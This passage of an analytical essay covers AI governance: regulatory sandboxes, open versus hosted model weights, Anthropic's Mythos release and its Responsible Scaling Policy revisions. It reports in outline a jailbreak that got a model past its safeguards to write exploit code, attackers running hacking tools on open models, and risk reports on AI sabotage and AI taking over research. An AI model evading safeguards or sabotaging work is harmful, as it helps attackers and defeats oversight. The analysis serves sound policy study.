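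In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots, one of which lets software issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the pilots could eventually run without human review. For now, two doctors must approve each acne prescription. To advance, the company must show that the software agrees with doctors at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and always stops when the rules require it. If a severe adverse event occurs, the software immediately returns to full human review.

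The office lists several laws it has supported, including a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. It does not attribute any of them to a pilot, although its agreement with ElizaChat may have informed the chatbot law.

| Programme | Participants | Length | Main measurements | Rule changed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock | 5 in the pilot, 7 in phase 2 | About a year per phase | Errors, out-of-scope output, expert views on how rules apply | None so far |
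| EU national sandboxes | 12 systems in Spain | Since 2025, with a limit for each trial | Compliance with the AI Act | None, though Spain issued guidelines |
| Utah's AI programme | At least 7 companies | 12 months, extendable to 3 years | In the Doctronic pilot, agreement with doctors, referrals and safety incidents | No law traced to a pilot, though the office tightened Doctronic's terms |

### Starting where errors are easy to check

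Some governments also publish advice on how to try out AI in their own work. Britain added an annex on test-and-learn methods to the Magenta Book, its guide to evaluating policy, in May 2026. The New Zealand Ministry for Regulation's *Grow as you learn* tells regulators to begin with narrow tasks, such as finding common themes in complaints, where staff can easily check the results and errors are unlikely to hurt anyone. Decisions on approvals and enforcement stay with officials. An agency should be able to stop each pilot without disrupting its main work, and the ministry warns that expanding too early creates problems that are "difficult to unwind".

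This advice limits the damage by choosing a safer task, whereas the hospital rule for sizing a test mainly varies the number of patients. The advice is sound as a way to start, but success with easy tasks is little evidence of how AI will do on hard ones. An agency that has used AI to sort complaints for a year has learned something about its staff and data but hardly anything about whether the software would judge a licence application fairly, though its staff may feel more confident.

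Utah's office requires more evidence as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to undo, and it has excluded controlled substances and emergency care from its prescribing pilots. In effect, it has added the "do not test" option missing from the hospital table.

### Why a limit matters when a company stays optimistic

Utah relies on the company for much of its evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, asked what a regulator should do when a company privately learns about a technology's dangers. In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful. The company learns more as it develops the technology and can stop at any time, but nobody can undo the development. The company also wants to go further than the regulator would, even when both hold the same beliefs, perhaps because others would bear part of the harm. The regulator does not know what the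 company will learn or how quickly, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

That policy has a fixed tax for taking part, no additional tax as research proceeds, and a hard quota, a level of development that the company may not exceed. Let *U*(*μ*, *l*) be the company's expected payoff from stopping at level *l* when the probability that the technology is beneficial is *μ*, and let *V*(*μ*, *l*) be the regulator's. Both sides start with the belief *μ*₀. The quota *L*\* is the level that maximises

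*U*(*μ*₀, *l*) − *U*(*μ*₀, 0) + *V*(*μ*₀, *l*),

which is the expected gain to both sides before anyone has learned anything. The tax is *U*(*μ*₀, *L*\*) − *U*(*μ*₀, 0), the company's whole expected gain from developing up to the quota. If the prospects look bad enough at the start, *L*\* is zero and development never begins.

Below the quota, the regulator can let the company decide when to stop. By the time the company is pessimistic enough to give up, the more cautious regulator would want it to give up too. A tax on each further step could make the company abandon a project that is still worthwhile.

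Good early test results can leave a company wanting to continue development when society would be better off if it stopped. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next stage yields 1 each to the company and society if the technology is beneficial. If it is harmful, the company loses 4 and society as a whole loses 19. The company expects to gain from continuing if the probability of harm is below 20 percent, but society expects to gain only if it is below 5 percent. Now suppose that early tests go well and the company's estimate falls from 15 to 10 percent. The company's expected payoff from continuing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, while society's is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. If the estimate had fallen to 1 percent, both would expect to gain, but the regulator cannot tell whether it fell to 10 percent or 1 percent.

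In this one-step example, a tax of 0.75 on the next stage would make the company stop at the right point. Taxes are less dependable over a long project. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard quota, a policy such as a constant tax on each unit of research can leave the regulator with unlimited losses in the worst case. In that case, the company learns nothing for a while and can then receive only bad news. As long as no disaster occurs, it becomes just optimistic enough to continue. This is a realistic danger for technologies that could cause a rare catastrophe, because each month without a disaster looks like evidence of safety. The quota works because it stops the company regardless of what it believes.

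However, a quota also stops a company that has good reason to think its technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let the regulator raise or lower the quota, but only in response to the regulator's own evidence, not the company's growing confidence. By that standard, Utah was right to start an independent review of Doctronic's results, and it should finish that review before Doctronic advances. The model has only one company and one regulator, so it does not cover rivals who race each other or move to a more lenient state. It also covers only how far development may go, and a 2026 model discussed later addresses its speed.

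### Unusual companies, small trials and lasting exemptions

Critics point out that companies volunteer for sandboxes, so participants may not resemble the rest of their industry. In the Airlock's second phase, 76 percent of applicants were no larger than a small business, and 68 percent of the products were still prototypes or at the pre-clinical stage. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they chose Utah partly for its mature sandbox. Companies in Europe may also be able to choose among countries. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies look for the most favourable country.

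A regulator can still find out whether a rule makes sense by testing it on companies that are not typical. The MHRA learned from one product that disclaimers do not keep a note-writing tool within its approved purpose. But a regulator that wants to relax a rule for everyone also needs to know how careless companies would behave, and it cannot learn that from volunteers. It could require later entrants to accept the same monthly reports and stopping rules as the volunteers, at least until it has seen how those entrants perform.

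Small trials also miss effects on a whole market. If most clinics handed renewals to software, they might stop employing people to handle them, and doctors might lose a routine chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A single software fault could also affect every patient on a drug at once, whereas doctors tend to make different mistakes. The MHRA's approach is to plan monitoring before a product goes on sale and continue it afterwards. That should catch errors in individual patients' records, but a change in how clinics operate is hard to detect without a comparison. American states could provide one if some of them wait while others expand.

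The remaining worry is that temporary exemptions will become permanent. Utah has strong legal protections against this, since the office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and participants gain no lasting right. Other proposals are looser. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that a federal bill introduced by Senator Ted Cruz in 2025 would allow waivers of up to ten years, long enough for an industry to come to depend on them.

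An end date may also be hard to enforce once people depend on the product. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". Closing the pilot would send those patients back to busy clinics. New Zealand's advice to design pilots that an agency can stop without disruption is therefore as important as the end date. Before allowing a trial to grow, officials should check that the old service could take patients back.

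### Can a government take a rule back?

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich think people debating AI rules exaggerate the consequences of a mistake. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they reject as a fallacy the choice between acting now, perhaps with the wrong rules, and waiting until it is too late. This choice, which is close to Collingridge's dilemma, assumes that governments have only one chance to regulate. When steam trains were new, they write, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. A government that makes such a mistake can correct its rules. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to collect evidence and revise rules continually rather than wait, which they compare to letting pollution continue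 before starting to clean up.

Their argument is convincing against people who treat the first AI law as final. The EU changed the AI Act within a year of the Commission announcing that it would do so, and Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57. But this reversal was easy because it postponed duties that had not yet begun, so the companies concerned had nothing to give up. It also owed little to experience, since almost no sandboxes were running, and a rule that is easy to change can still fail to improve if nobody has gathered the evidence. Parliament said that standards and support were not ready, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser mention pressure from the American government.

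Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser acknowledge that rules usually persist, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. Whether a rule persists also depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. Utah's exemptions lapse unless officials renew them, while an ordinary law stays in force until a legislature repeals it. A rule also becomes harder to reverse as jobs and habits adapt to it, which is what happened with the car in Collingridge's example. People who profit from a rule tend to be organised and know what they would lose, while those a better rule would protect may not know that it would help them.

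Repealing a rule, even quickly, ends the permission it gave but does not undo what companies already did under it. A state can stop faulty prescription software the same day, but it cannot recall model weights that companies published while the rule allowed it.

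## Published model weights and staged access

Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone with powerful enough computers can run the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model over the internet. These developers can start with a few selected users and admit more later, which is called staged access.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down within about a day because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. The news site 404 Media reported that users had already downloaded the models and posted copies elsewhere. The copies don't seem to have done much harm, but Microsoft would have had no better way to retrieve them if they had been dangerous.

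A publisher cannot repair the copies either. It can offer a corrected version, but someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one. Users can also retrain a model on their own examples, which can remove its safeguards. Since the model runs on their own computers, the publisher never sees their requests. Anthropic, by contrast, stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

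Starting with a small group gives little protection once the developer has shared the weights outside the company. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download a copy. Like the release of rabbits in Victoria, a small release of weights can become a large one without anyone deciding to expand it.

### The case for publishing

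Permanent publication also helps researchers, who can inspect a model, change it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Kirk and colleagues needed an open-weight model for their study of warm and cold chatbots because they had to alter its internal workings. A company that only hosts its model decides which outsiders may study it and how closely.

Defenders can use open models too. A bank can use one to check its own code for flaws without sending the code to another company. In an assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for defence as well as attack.

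Open models also limit the power of the few companies that can train the best models, and of the governments that regulate those companies. In June 2026 the American government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic then shut the models down for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A government order could not have cut off people who already had the weights on their own machines.

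These are good reasons to publish most models. They are weaker for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because researchers can study it under supervision instead, and once it is published, no one can take it back from an attacker.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's first open-weight language model since 2019 for more safety tests. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in August.

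OpenAI researchers studied the worst that a malicious user might do with gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with other developers' open-weight models and with o3, which OpenAI hosts without releasing its weights.

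Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, and o3 was below the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls "High". Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish.

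This is a good way to prepare for an irreversible step, because OpenAI learned about the danger in the laboratory while it could still decide not to publish the weights.

But OpenAI designed the attack, set the danger level and judged the result, and it tried to maximise the model's abilities in only two fields. The estimate also reflects 2025 training methods. Copies of gpt-oss will still be around when attackers have better methods, so a developer should want the result to be well below the danger level.

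### What a release adds to the risk

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is a version of the "marginal risk" test, which measures how much danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. Banning a model does not make anyone safer if the advice it gives is already in any library. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found that most earlier studies of misuse had not assessed marginal risk.

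The test has a weakness when developers apply it repeatedly, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may publish any model that raises the expected damage from misuse by no more than 10 percent. Ten successive releases that each raise it by 8 percent would all pass, but together they would multiply the expected damage by 1.08¹⁰, or about 2.2.

A fixed limit avoids this problem, and OpenAI also used one. It asked whether gpt-oss could reach the "High" level, a question whose answer does not depend on what other companies have published. Developers need both comparisons because the fixed limit catches a gradual build-up, while the marginal comparison shows whether holding back a particular model would achieve anything.

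If a similar open model already exists, publishing another adds little danger, but it also adds less benefit for researchers and defenders than its publisher may suggest.

### How attackers use open models

The NCSC blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* shows why developers should measure more than new abilities. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were taking automated hacking software written for testing an organisation's own defences and running it with cheap open models, or with hosted models they accessed through illegal resellers.

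The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools did change the speed, cost and persistence of attacks. The software searches exhaustively and learns from its failures immediately, so it can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. A developer that tested its model only for capabilities that attackers did not already have would have found no cause for concern.

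Parts of the report complicate the case against open weights, though. Some attackers used hosted models through resellers, and the agency believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, at least for now. The agency did not say how many attacks depended on open models, so readers cannot tell from the report how much a ban on publishing those models would have helped.

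### GPT-2 and an argument about caution

OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI was worried about misuse, so in February it published only a small version and gave some journalists a limited demonstration of the full model. It published larger versions in May and August and the largest in November. OpenAI couldn't undo a release, but it could withhold the next larger version if the last one caused trouble.

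The harm OpenAI feared from GPT-2 never came. Many academic researchers had thought from the start that the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own replica of the full model, three months before OpenAI released the original.

The disagreement resumed in March 2025, when OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as outsized and attributed it to the belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. It now expected gradual progress and favoured iterative deployment.

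Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that the release had been iterative deployment. He said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step, and that none of this had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He was more concerned about the lesson OpenAI seemed to be drawing, which he feared would set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

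Brundage is right that a harmless outcome does not show that the caution was a mistake. Suppose a delay causes society a loss of 1 and has a 5 percent chance of preventing a loss of 100. The delay prevents an expected loss of 5, five times the loss it causes, but 19 times out of 20 it will look unnecessary afterwards. To show that OpenAI was too cautious, a critic would need to argue that the danger was implausible given what people knew in February 2019. Some critics argued this at the time, so their case does not rest on hindsight.

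Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, raised a different objection to OpenAI's account. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes them little each time. He doubted that successive models would always be so similar. A year later, Anthropic had a model that was unusually far ahead of its predecessors in one dangerous skill.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

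On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It also promised a public report within 90 days and planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

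Its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers the restricted stage, in which the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were both real and serious.

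Repairs went much more slowly. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up. Anthropic expected many more patches soon and thought its count had missed some, but concluded that the main obstacle was now checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

In response to that result, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It also invited about 150 more organisations, many of which supply software to others in fields such as power, water and health care. A trial with willing participants had revealed a problem that laboratory tests would probably have missed, and the company changed its plan while access was still limited.

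### How large was the gain?

Outsiders had trouble checking whether the restrictions were necessary, although the British government's AI Security Institute did test the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. A sceptic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* therefore overstated the problem when he or she complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate.

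The research group Epoch AI later combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

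The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already found. Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

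These findings support the decision to restrict access, because attackers need to exploit a flaw as well as find it, and the jump was clearest in exploitation. The findings also support Trager's concern, because experience with earlier models would have been a poor guide to one that was 7 months ahead of schedule.

### From restricted access to general release

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is a newer model of the same class. Existing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

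The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that it deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to flag many harmless requests too.

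| Date in 2026 | Who had access | What Anthropic said about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | It needed to make progress on them |
| 22 May | About 50 organisations | No company had strong enough ones |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | It had yet to develop the ones it needed |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and partners (Mythos 5) | They were robust enough for general release |
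| 12 June | Nobody | It believed that the reported bypass was minor |
| 1 July | The public again, and some partners | A new classifier blocked the reported bypass over 99 percent of the time |

### Evidence or the calendar?

The statement that the safeguards were ready came only a week after the statement that Anthropic had yet to develop them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted how quickly the company had expanded access from a handful of organisations to the public.

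Such a system takes more than a week to build, so the work must have been well advanced by 2 June. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the month before launch. It may also have relaxed its aim of precision. On 2 June it described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, while the ones it released a week later were strong but imprecise. That trade-off is reasonable, because sending a harmless request to a weaker model does far less damage than allowing a successful attack.

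Anthropic also had test results from outsiders it paid to look for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours. This is useful evidence, but it cannot confidently rule out a technique that takes about 330 hours of work to find. If testers find such a technique once in every *M* hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000/*M*), which is 5 percent when *M* is about 330. A hundred attackers would put in 330 hours in less than half of an eight-hour day. This comparison assumes that attackers are as skilled as the testers, and many would not be.

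The AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, but Anthropic still released the model. Anthropic argued that no model can be completely secure, and that it could make any remaining jailbreak slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone used it widely.

Evidence clearly influenced the release. But Anthropic had not published which test results would allow or block it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence determined the date. Utah set such a rule for its acne pilot, and Anthropic could likewise have named the testers, the hours of testing and the kind of failure that would delay the release.

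The restricted stage could not have supplied all of this evidence, however long it lasted. Project Glasswing's partners were defenders, so their use taught Anthropic a great deal about flaws and patches but very little about how criminals would try to get around a classifier. A company can learn this by hiring people to attack the system and by admitting the public in small groups. Anthropic did stage some subscribers' access to Fable 5, but it did so because it was short of computing capacity.

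### Switching a hosted model off

Within three days, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When the government learned of their report, it imposed the export controls described earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

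Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair. The company trained a new classifier with the government's help, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The episode took 19 days. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could still have trained the classifier but could not have made anyone use it.

The power to switch a model off does not ensure that the right people will use it at the right time. Anthropic thought the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, and the government forced the shutdown. There was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before someone acts. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily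 others could find it. The first score applies the marginal risk test to a fault in a model instead of a whole release.

A shutdown also does not undo past harm. An attacker who has stolen a company's data still has it. A rival that has collected enough of a model's answers can use them to train and publish its own model, which is why Anthropic's classifiers look for such attempts. Staged access preserves option value only while the weights stay secure and others cannot rebuild the model from its outputs.

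### How rivals shorten the time for learning

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months of June 2026, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Open models were not far behind in some respects. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. A safety evaluation cited by Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, found it competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

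Such a deadline looks tight given the figures from Project Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that its open-source scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. To fix them all within six months, maintainers would have to patch about 650 a month. If the 75 known patches all came in the six weeks after the April announcement, maintainers had been patching about 50 a month. The true rate was probably higher and likely to rise, but it would have to increase many times over to meet the deadline, and users would then still have to install the patches.

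Competition also weakens the case for waiting. A company that expects a rival to publish a similar model in six months can argue that delaying its own release prevents at most six months of harm. If several companies reason this way, each can justify releasing a little earlier because of the others, which leaves less time to learn even though none of them has new evidence of safety.

Controlling a hosted model achieves much less once an equivalent open model exists. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anyone who had downloaded Kimi's weights could therefore have produced it throughout the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

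## AI companies' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published rules for which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. It is supposed to settle in advance, for all of the company's models, the kind of question that Anthropic left open before it released Fable 5. Companies test the policy itself and revise it as they gain experience.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply stricter safeguards.

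Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 rules for releasing a model aim mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help making chemical or biological weapons. To meet them, Anthropic built classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models that advanced would need.

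Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was supposed to pause if it could not provide those safeguards.

### The case for starting with imperfect rules

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gave the fullest defence of this approach in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He began by comparing AI with older industries. A nuclear regulator can estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core, and a drug regulator can ask for trials that measure effects chosen in advance. An AI company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a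 biological weapon has to work out which weapons and steps the model could help with, which kinds of people it could help, and whether its safeguards would stop them. The company has no past incidents to count, and it may not get good answers until a dangerous model exists.

Karnofsky thought that mature risk management could take decades to develop. He therefore found it unappealing to delay AI until then, as some people wanted, or to delay regulation, as others did. He argued that companies should instead treat a framework like a new product, releasing a basic version early and improving it as they notice problems.

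Karnofsky admitted that rules made this way would often be "under-explained and under-justified". He thought critics would achieve more by asking how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists and resolves the open questions, than by attacking the lack of rigour. He was dissatisfied with the companies by that standard, because they had published few revisions by the end of 2024. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He later helped write one of Anthropic's risk reports.

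Karnofsky's argument is convincing as a reply to people who would have waited for better science before writing any rules, because in 2024 the realistic alternative to a vague framework was usually no framework. A company can also amend its own policy quickly, whereas a government faces a new political fight over each amendment. He therefore suggested that legislators require companies to publish their practices and submit to outside audits, but leave the details to the companies.

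The comparison with products is weaker when it comes to feedback. OpenAI learned within days that its April 2025 update flattered people. A company whose safeguards against biological weapons are too weak may not find out for years, and then only because of an attack. Using a framework soon shows whether its rules are workable, but gives much less evidence of whether they are strict enough. A company therefore risks correcting mainly the faults that make the rules burdensome, because those are easier to see.

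For the same reason, the number of revisions is a poor measure of progress. A company can revise its framework every month and weaken it each time.

### From version 1 to version 3

Anthropic took 13 months to produce version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* presented the changes as lessons from a year of using the policy. Many of the changes gave the company more flexibility. Two smaller revisions followed in spring 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed the policy's basic design.

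| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Anthropic will not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will pursue some safeguards whatever its rivals do, and recommends a stricter set for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Requirements at higher ASLs, mostly still to be written | Public goals that are not binding, with Anthropic grading its own progress |
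| Reporting on risk | An early report on safeguards in May 2025 | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes. The company had built better classifiers to comply with it, and ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. California, New York and the EU had also started to require frameworks from the most advanced developers.

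One of Anthropic's three reasons for the redesign was that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, since knowing biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Such studies fail the second of the five questions because their evidence arrives after the next decision.

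The other reasons were external. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models reached worrying levels, but the American federal government had become more interested in competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

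### Did Anthropic loosen its promises as they began to bind?

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included version 3 in a list of complaints about Anthropic in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his charge as being that the company abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He pointed to costly safety measures Anthropic had taken, such as delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering biology requests, and argued that the company can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the front.

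Karnofsky had expected this reaction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the change, he acknowledged a move away from "hard commitments" but noted that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. People who thought Anthropic had bound itself permanently had therefore misread the policy, though Karnofsky conceded that this was an easy mistake to make.

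The charge is largely right about the timing. Anthropic says that some models had clearly approached its thresholds and that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Its reasons for the change are also credible. But a stopping rule is meant for cases where a company cannot provide the required safeguards. Anthropic replaced the rule because it found those safeguards out of reach, which was a reason to apply the rule instead.

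Anthropic can reply that a pause by one company may do little good if its rivals continue, but this was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals. A clearer policy would have stated from the start how many competitors had to make the same promise for Anthropic to keep it. Version 3 constrains the company less than version 2 did, though it probably describes more accurately what the company will do.

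### The revisions as PDSA cycles

The hospital studies judged projects by how closely they followed the method's rules. The same criteria give Anthropic's revisions a mixed score.

| Criterion | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated prediction | Weak | Anthropic's account of what it hoped the policy would do has no dates or measures |
| Small scale | Good for risk reports, poor for the main promise | Anthropic practised the reports before requiring them, but the promise covered all its dangerous models at once |
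| Regular data | Fair, and improving | Reports now follow a schedule, but new models can arrive faster |
| Documented learning | Good | Anthropic dates each version and has published an account of what failed |

The risk reports are the best example of a small test. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's existing models might take harmful actions on their own. Anthropic published it explicitly as practice for obligations that the policy might impose later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the report, as did a second team inside Anthropic. Four months later, version 3 of the policy made risk reports a requirement.

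Anthropic also documents its failures better than most hospital teams do. For example, it wrote that its thresholds had not created the agreement about risk it had hoped for. Readers can sometimes follow a correction in detail. When Anthropic revised its February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed both versions and listed the differences between its two reviews.

The goals in version 3 could improve the weak score for predictions. One is to develop a way of attacking Anthropic's own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. An outsider could eventually check whether Anthropic had met that goal. However, a company can let a goal lapse if nothing forces it to set a new one. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) noted in November that Anthropic's list had no current goal for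 alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. Anthropic may have finished an earlier goal, but alignment was one of the four areas that the list was supposed to cover.

Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). Karnofsky had asked for this faster pace of revision. But the changes between the February and August risk reports included new thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Changing a threshold between two reports makes it harder for readers to tell whether the risk has changed or only the definition.

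### What the risk reports can show

A safety framework can work only if the company knows how dangerous its models are. METR's reviews are the best evidence of how well Anthropic knows this. In them, METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but found the arguments for them inadequate.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about the risk that AI systems could take over research and development in some field, including AI itself, and speed it up dangerously. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, partly based on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating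 it.

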